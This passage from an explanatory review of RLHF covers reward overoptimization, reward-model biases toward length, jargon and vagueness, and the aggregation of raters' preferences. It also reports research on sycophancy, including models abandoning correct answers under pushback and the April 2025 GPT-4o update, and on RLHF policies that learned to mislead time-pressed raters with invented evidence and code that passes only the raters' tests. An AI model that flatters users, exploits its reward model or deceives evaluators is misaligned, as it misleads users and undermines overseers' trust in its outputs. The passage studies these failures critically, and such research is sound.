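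| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With KL penalty, reference policy updated regularly | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| With gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, beating the next best method by 1.1 to 6.4 points. It helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, regularly updating the reference policy worked slightly better. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the outputs and had also supplied the comparisons that trained the reward models, so the results measure how well the policies satisfied that judge, and people might have chosen differently.

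The KL penalty worked better here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment, even though all the runs stopped early. One possible reason is that Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers. PPO's built-in limit on updates would then have had no effect, so the KL penalty could have had a larger one.

On the mathematics task with a language model as grader, gradient regularization raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for a KL penalty and 1.9% for no penalty. The researchers acknowledge that if the reward model overrates a broad range of similar answers, gradient regularization has no narrow peak to avoid and could even steer training toward those answers.

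### Whether RLHF has to stop after a few hundred updates

Karpathy says developers run RLHF for perhaps a few hundred updates and then have to stop, because with further training the model learns to exploit the reward model. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can go on for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, so he regards RLHF as a small improvement at the end of training and "not RL" in the full sense.

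Some recent runs fit his figure. StepFun trained STEP3-VL-10B for 300 rounds on prompts without definite answers, although a round can contain several updates. Ackermann and colleagues trained on general instructions for 500 to 1,000 steps, but they used early stopping, so the best version may have come sooner.

Wolf and colleagues trained for far more than a few hundred updates. Each of their four rounds had 6,000 steps, so a policy trained through all four took 24,000. The gold reward was higher after the last round than after the first, despite some overoptimization. These results rule out a universal limit of a few hundred updates, but they come from small networks and a simulated rater. Quality may also have peaked partway through a round, so some of the steps may not have helped.

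The number of updates is a poor measure of how far a policy has been optimized. A thousand tiny updates may move a policy less than a hundred large ones. Gao and colleagues also found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a policy that moved 1 nat in 100 steps would move about 25 nats in 500. It makes more sense to limit the policy's distance from its starting point, and the right limit depends on the reward model and the training method.

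The contrast with checkable tasks is also less sharp than Karpathy suggests. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy on harder mathematics problems with an automatic check and no regularization, accuracy on the most difficult fifth of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, a much milder failure than a collapse into nonsense. Accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly over the same period. The checker graded each answer correctly, but maximizing the average reward still favored easy questions.

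The evidence supports him on the central point. With a fixed reward model, extra computation eventually stops improving the answers, and no remedy tested so far has removed that limit. RLHF can still scale if developers keep adding comparisons and use larger reward models, but it would scale slowly, based on Aouad and colleagues' figures. A checker for mathematics can grade new problems with almost no further effort, whereas every improvement to a reward model for jokes needs more human judgments or a better way to use the ones developers already have.

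## Biases the reward model copies from raters or exaggerates

More comparisons help a reward model predict raters' choices, but raters sometimes choose an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Suppose two jokes about pelicans are equally funny and raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that gives the longer joke a 60% chance of being picked has copied the raters' bias, and one that gives it a 90% chance has exaggerated it.

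An exaggerated bias is a prediction error that better training can correct, since the raters' own choices show that 90% is too high. A copied bias matches the raters' choices, so the reward model does well on held-out comparisons, and collecting more of the same comparisons only confirms the bias. A developer can remove it only by changing how raters judge or by overruling them.

Training the policy can enlarge the bias whether the reward model copied it or exaggerated it, because a small β magnifies differences in score. A 60% preference for the longer answer corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41. If a policy writes the longer answer half the time, ideal training at β = 0.1 raises that share to 98%. So a policy that always writes long answers does not prove that its reward model exaggerated the raters' bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF dramatically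 amplified a slight lean toward longer answers in the preference data.

A preference about style is not necessarily a bias, since raters who choose a numbered list may be right that it is easier to read. Comparing the reward model with its raters can show whether it exaggerates their preferences, but only a standard independent of those raters can show that they are wrong.

### Answer pairs that differ in one feature

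Longer answers often contain more information, so ordinary comparisons cannot isolate the effect of length. In a cleaner test, people and the reward model choose between the same two versions of an answer, which differ only in the feature being studied. The researcher then compares their choices.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user affect human preferences and reward model scores. A language model rewrote an answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compared the two rewrites, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel. In one pair, a plain sentence about blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote determined the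 preferred answer. Four open reward models, all trained on the same public data, also scored pairs.

Disagreement is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority chose differently. The last column of the table shows how it changed after a correction described below.

| Feature added | Reward models' choices | Change in disagreement after correction |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | Chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people | +4.7 points |
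| Agreement with the user | Chose the agreeing version about as often as people, or less | +3.8 points |
| Length | Chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs | −3.4 points |
| Jargon | Chose the jargon much more often than people | −17.1 points |
| Vagueness | Chose the vague version much more often than people | −22.8 points |

The reward models' preference for lists seems to come from the raters. For jargon and vagueness, the models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

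Reward models can match people's average preferences and still disagree with them on individual pairs. Disagreement on lists was only about 15%, but if people and a reward model each independently chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, they would disagree on just 19%. The reward models may have learned that lists are good without learning when a list suits the question. On agreement with the user, the reward models disagreed with people about 41% of the time, despite the similar averages.

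The test can also make a copied bias look exaggerated, because it counts only which version scored higher, not by how much. If raters prefer the longer version of every joke 60% of the time, a perfectly calibrated reward model always scores it 0.41 higher, so it picks the longer version in 100% of pairs, while a majority of three raters would pick it in about 65%. Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with individual votes would avoid this distortion. But it cannot explain the results on jargon and vagueness, since a calibrated reward model would agree with the majority more often than not.

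Reward models may favor jargon because their training data slightly favors it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the models. When only one answer used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists. But people liked jargon less when it was the only difference between answers, so the technical answers may have won for other reasons, such as greater detail. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

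Replacing human raters with language models would not have solved this. Three commercial models acting as judges chose the version that agreed with the user in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

A confident tone was not one of the five features, and it needs a slightly different test. "The bridge opened in 1932" is better than "The bridge probably opened in 1932" if the date is right and worse if it is wrong. A useful set of pairs would therefore contain both correct and incorrect claims. A reward model that always favors the confident version, or always the hedged one, has learned to reward tone regardless of accuracy.

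### Matched training pairs and length control

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on the new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often people and reward models chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on the first RewardBench hardly changed.

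Disagreement grew for two features, lists and agreement with the user. The reward models had not favored these more than people did, so the correction made the models favor them less than people do. This can happen because the feature always appears in the losing answer of the new pairs, which teaches the reward model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. A developer who wants the model to treat the feature as irrelevant could add pairs so that it appears equally often in winning and losing answers. Measuring people's preferences first would also show which features need no correction.

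Length corrections have a similar drawback. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study by Bu and colleagues that tested two methods. One balances the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the data, and the other gives the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences overall. They more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters had favored the longer answer because the task called for length, as a request for a detailed travel plan may.

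Removing one shortcut can lead the policy to rely more on others. If agreeing with the user and sounding certain still raise the score, a length penalty makes them easier ways to gain reward than writing longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies these two features as the most likely to interact with a length correction, so a developer who controls for length should test for them as well.

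Length control is safer in an evaluation, where it corrects the comparison without changing what the policy learns. The same paper cites a study of crowdsourced comparisons in which controlling for length substantially changed the ranking of models.

### Raters and reward models that prefer agreement

Sycophancy is easier to study than style because many of the disputed answers are factual. If a user says something false, researchers can check whether raters preferred a correction. In the classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

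All five models showed sycophancy. They praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it. When challenged on a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to find out whether raters favored answers that agreed with the user. GPT-4 labeled how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which one the rater chose. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but its effect was small, since no single feature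 changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that probability.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions to test whether a reward model favors agreement over accuracy. For each one, the researchers obtained a correction and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To get the persuasive answer, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

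Human raters compared the agreeing answers only with corrections that included an explanation. They too usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were not the users who held the false beliefs, and they could not look anything up, so their choices measure how well they could spot a persuasive falsehood rather than how much they enjoyed being agreed with.

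Optimizing against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback more often. It was already somewhat sycophantic when that stage began.

The reward model also often picked sycophantic answers when truthful ones were available. The researchers told a policy to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used the reward model to pick one. About 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose. Adding a user's request for truthful answers to the reward model's input improved its choices somewhat.

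### When optimization increases agreement

These mixed results make more sense in light of a formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose that a user has a false belief and that the reference policy agrees with it in a share p of its answers. In the notation used here, ideal training changes that share by

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. If the reference policy never agrees, p is 0 and there is nothing to amplify. Otherwise, agreement grows whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

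When training is gentle (large β), comparing average scores is enough to predict whether the policy will agree more or less often. With stronger training, a few high-scoring answers can reverse the result. Suppose a policy agrees with the user half the time and corrects them the other half. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 1% score 5 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.05. At β = 1, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 48%. At β = 0.5, it raises the share to 97%, because the rare answers that score 5 become much more common.

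Strong preferences in a few pairs can also outweigh weak preferences in many, because the learned scores depend on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement. If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, that average is about −0.11. The reward model would then favor corrections on average, even though most raters prefer agreement in most pairs.

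Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested something false or challenged a correct answer, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. This fits the mixed results for Claude 2, since the overall effect depends on which prompts a developer uses.

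They also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is β × log(m₁/m₀), or about 1.7 in the example at β = 0.5. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that a penalty of this kind reduces sycophancy in best-of-N selection. However, agreement is hard to detect automatically. A policy can endorse a belief through what it leaves out, and training against a faulty detector would reward it for doing so.

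Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse if the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They did not test this, but chatbot users judge answers to their own prompts when they give feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

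OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, added that the update had introduced, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

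A change of weights can do this even if every signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user feedback. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall, but with weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

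Several checks failed to stop the release:

- **Automated tests.** The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy.
- **User trials.** A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly.

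OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision. The user trials were poorly suited to catching the problem because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will score well on both the trials and the reward.

The episode is the clearest case in which user feedback appears to have contributed to sycophancy in a widely used product, but it is weaker evidence about comparisons by paid raters. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

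OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to expert testers. It also said it would revise how it uses feedback to favor users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target for advice than a thumbs-up, but it is slower and harder to measure.

### Users who prefer flattering advice

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it. Measuring whether a model changes its answer can show that it gave in to the user, but not whether the user felt flattered, noticed, or took the advice.

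*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on interpersonal conflicts. Participants interacted with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got sycophantic answers were less willing to repair the conflict. Yet in two studies, participants rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to return to it.

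The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. This may be why participants became less willing to make amends, though the researchers tested this only in an exploratory analysis. The effects appeared across a broad population, not just among people who were vulnerable or unfamiliar with the technology.

A reward model that perfectly predicted these participants' ratings would copy their bias, favoring the answers that made them less willing to repair their relationships. More feedback of the same kind would not correct this. Willingness to repair a conflict is an imperfect standard for good advice, because it is only a stated intention and some apologies are not owed.

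### How far RLHF is the cause

Sycophancy may begin before RLHF, even though there is evidence that raters reward agreement. Internet text contains many examples of people deferring to one another, and a model trained to predict that text may learn to defer too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies with conflicting results. One found that large models already agreed with users' opinions before RLHF, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Another found that OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy.

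Part of the conflict comes from measuring deference by counting changed answers. Suppose that two models give the correct answer and a user suggests a wrong one, which shifts the log-odds by 1.5 units toward the wrong answer in both models. If the first model initially favors the correct answer by 1 unit, or about 2.7 to 1, it changes its answer. If the second favors it by 4 units, it does not. The second looks more independent, although the user influenced both equally. Training after the base stage tends to make models more certain, so counting changed answers can hide their deference.

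Yao and colleagues therefore used four sets of multiple-choice questions to measure the lead and the push separately in 13 versions of open models, from base to release. They found two behaviors with different origins.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, and later training kept that order. When the user objected in conversation without offering a reason or another answer, base models largely kept their answers, but every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

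Even the second behavior is not clearly due to RLHF. Some of the later versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not yet any training on preferences. The preference stage that the researchers examined used DPO, which has no separate reward model. However, another study they cite finds that giving way increases mainly at the preference stage, so that stage may strengthen a tendency that begins in supervised fine-tuning.

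The evidence best supports the view that RLHF contributes to sycophancy. Raters somewhat favor agreement, reward models learn this preference on a sizable minority of prompts, and optimizing on those prompts increases agreement. The evidence does not show that RLHF alone creates sycophancy, or that a model trained without it would never defer. Training otherwise identical models with and without the comparisons that favor agreement would measure how much those comparisons contribute.

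### Wrong answers that raters find convincing

Raters can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with flattery. If they have too little time to check an answer, training may reward answers that seem right, even if they are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known correct answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the second task, the policy wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The readers and students earned more for correct judgments.

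The researchers trained the reading policy with two reward models, one for this task and one for general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
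|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies barely became more accurate. With the task reward model, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so neither group had become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting.

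The trained policies defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that raters wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test.

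The setup has serious problems, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading policy received only a fragment of each passage during training, limited to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, the fragment lacked the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not receive the passage. The policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, so training could improve little besides persuasion. In the programming task, the software truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

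Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer policy that could handle the full passages, let it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passages too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer policy but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the passages.

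This is one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original figures show how often ordinary RLHF leads models to do so. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the choices as realistic. They argue that many developers truncate long texts and that hurried raters cannot check a long article either.

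The reply is somewhat persuasive for unverifiable tasks, where raters often lack the information to judge an answer, as with advice whose results appear only months later. But the reward model in the original experiment had even less information than the hurried readers, who could consult the passage. The study is good evidence that optimizing against an uninformed judge produces convincing errors, though it does not reliably estimate the size of the effect when the judge can see the relevant material.

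### Helping raters judge better

The most obvious remedy is to give readers more time. A passage of 5,000 tokens has about 3,700 words, and reading it at 240 words a minute takes around 15 minutes, five times as long as the readers had. The benchmark's answer key came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so its creators evidently thought that careful readers could reach reliable answers. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, and allowing 15 minutes would make each judgment about five times as expensive.

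Raters benefit from expertise and access to sources only if they can use them. The programmers in the study knew Python and could run the code, yet they accepted almost half of the trained policy's faulty programs. The readers had the passage but could not read it all. For a factual answer, a developer could point raters to the relevant paragraph instead of a whole document. But if the policy picks the paragraph, it may choose one that supports its mistake, as Wen and colleagues saw their policies do with passages.

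Adding raters removes individual raters' mistakes but not misconceptions they share. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to improve a reward model, but conclude that non-experts alone may struggle to eliminate sycophancy.

Critiques written by a language model can help raters find flaws, but they can also describe flaws that do not exist. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, raters missed more than half of the deliberately hidden flaws even with critiques. Suppose that 20% of answers are flawed and that critiques help raters find an extra 18% of those flaws, the same gain as in these experiments. This corrects 3.6% of all judgments. If false critiques also lead raters to reject 5% of the sound answers, they make 4% of all judgments wrong, and raters end up slightly less accurate than before. A test of critiques therefore has to count both the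 flaws raters find and the sound answers they wrongly reject.

Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tested such help on the subtle, misleading errors that training against raters tends to produce. They also tried to detect errors by probing the policy's internal activity. A similar probe had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but probing did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained policy. Artificial errors can thus make a remedy look better than it is, so tests should include wrong answers from a policy already trained against the raters' preferences.

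## What is lost when many raters become one score

Raters who make no mistakes can still disagree. One person likes dry jokes and another likes silly ones, and both can judge well by their own standards. A reward model usually has no information about who made each comparison, so it gives each joke one score for everybody.

### Counting preferences without measuring their strength

Suppose that answer X is better than answer Y for 60% of people, who each gain 1 unit from it, and worse for the other 40%, who each lose 5. If everybody chooses the answer that suits them, X wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of X. But the average effect of giving people X instead of Y is

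0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

The comparisons show how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of the harm this could do. A company asks users of its college-admissions chatbot whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

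Real raters are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If each person in the first example followed their own Bradley-Terry model, those who gain 1 from X would choose it 73% of the time, and those who lose 5 would choose it 0.7% of the time. X would then win only 44% of comparisons, and Y would get the higher fitted score.

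A developer could instead ask people to rate each answer and fit the reward model to the average rating. Ratings would capture the strength of people's preferences, but they would also depend on how harsh each rater is, a problem that comparisons avoid. Averaging also assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, and it would give people with extreme opinions more influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

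### A cycle that no score can represent

Three raters rank three jokes. The first prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Each rater is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one.

No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three jokes the same score and predicts that every pair splits evenly. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as guessing, while a model that predicted the two-to-one splits would reach 0.64. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would not close this gap.

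### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, and momentary lapses of judgment. The researchers prove that a Bradley-Terry model combines these influences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its probability of beating another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

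At the lowest loss, the total number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually won. A higher score raises an answer's predicted wins against every rival, so answers with more wins must get higher scores. This assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the network can give each answer any score.

The answer with the highest Borda count may lose a direct vote. Suppose that three raters prefer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A:

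| Answer | Share of raters preferring it to the others | Borda count (own answer left out) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.2 |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. This outcome is not obviously bad, since B is everyone's first or second choice and two raters put A last. The result's dependence on C is more worrying. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have scored higher than B.

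Raters can also exploit the rule. If the three who favor A pretend that B is worse than C, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who want a chatbot to share their politics might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one proposed defense, which is to combine ratings through a median so that raters gain little by misreporting.

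The Borda count often does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by their average value to people if individual values vary around that average with the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Ordinary random error may come close to meeting this condition. Opinions about the Pell Grant don't meet it, because they vary far more than opinions about most content. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many there are.

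### Predicting a range of scores

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the network gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If A's mean is 1 point higher, this probability is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

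Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on a public Anthropic dataset. Raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The instruction was hidden context because the reward models did not receive it. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

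| Training comparisons | Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows both use the network with evenly spaced scores. When it only predicted a range, harmful answers did better than with the standard model. The improvement came from scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its range, which penalizes answers that do well by one standard and badly by the other. The same change lowered the rate from 30.5% to 20.3% in the version that outputs a mean and standard deviation.

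The experiment tested reward models, not policies trained with them, and the disagreement came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different values. In creative work, a policy trained on the cautious score would learn to write jokes that nobody minds, even when other jokes have a higher average score. A joke with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 would score about −3.7 at the 1st percentile, while a bland joke with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score about 0.

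The ranges are also useful without the caution, because they show developers where raters disagree. In the version with evenly spaced scores, differences between answers explained 63% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 53% on the harmlessness data, and only 41% on the two combined.

### How much average satisfaction can suffer

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a policy trained on comparisons can fall short of the policy that would satisfy people most on average. They define a method's distortion as

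distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

in the worst case over all possible populations. Utility is the value of an answer to one person, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may deliver only half of what was possible.

Their analysis assumes that each person follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is sigmoid(s × (utility of A − utility of B)). The sharpness s is the same for everyone. (The paper calls it β, which here stands for the KL penalty.) The analysis covers one prompt with a fixed list of answers and an unlimited number of comparisons. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

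(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

Gölz and colleagues suggest setting s to 4.6, which means a person picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. The limit is then about 2.34.

A population close to this limit shows why the loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 19% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The other 81% get 0.1 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The minority chooses the special answer over an ordinary one 99% of the time and the majority does so 39% of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between ordinary answers also split evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but no method can identify it from comparisons that all split about evenly.

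The next table gives the bounds at s = 4.6. Nash learning, which trains a policy on preferences between pairs of answers without scoring individual answers, reaches the limit exactly.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on KL divergence | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | at most 2.34 |
| RLHF or DPO | more than 2.34, at most 5.50 | can grow exponentially with s |

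The exponential result for RLHF depends on a special case in which raters mostly see comparisons involving an answer C that the reference policy almost never writes. To fit those comparisons well, the reward model fits the rare ones between A and B poorly. The KL limit then keeps the policy away from C, so it has to choose between A and B, where the scores are least reliable.

Haghtalab, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since qualified this result. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the reference policy generates. Without this mismatch, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards achieves the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. This gives developers another reason to collect comparisons on the policy's own answers.

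All these bounds describe worst cases, so they do not predict how much satisfaction an actual chatbot loses. They also concern only average satisfaction, which can be high even when a policy serves some people badly.

### Who the raters are

If people with different backgrounds prefer different answers, the choice of raters affects the result, and the pool of raters can be small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Anthropic dataset in the experiment on hidden context has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters. The paper's own public dataset, collected at Meta, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

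They also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same countries. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests that expressed different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone grieving a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models in English. Nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. The range of values in those answers covered only 41% of the participants.

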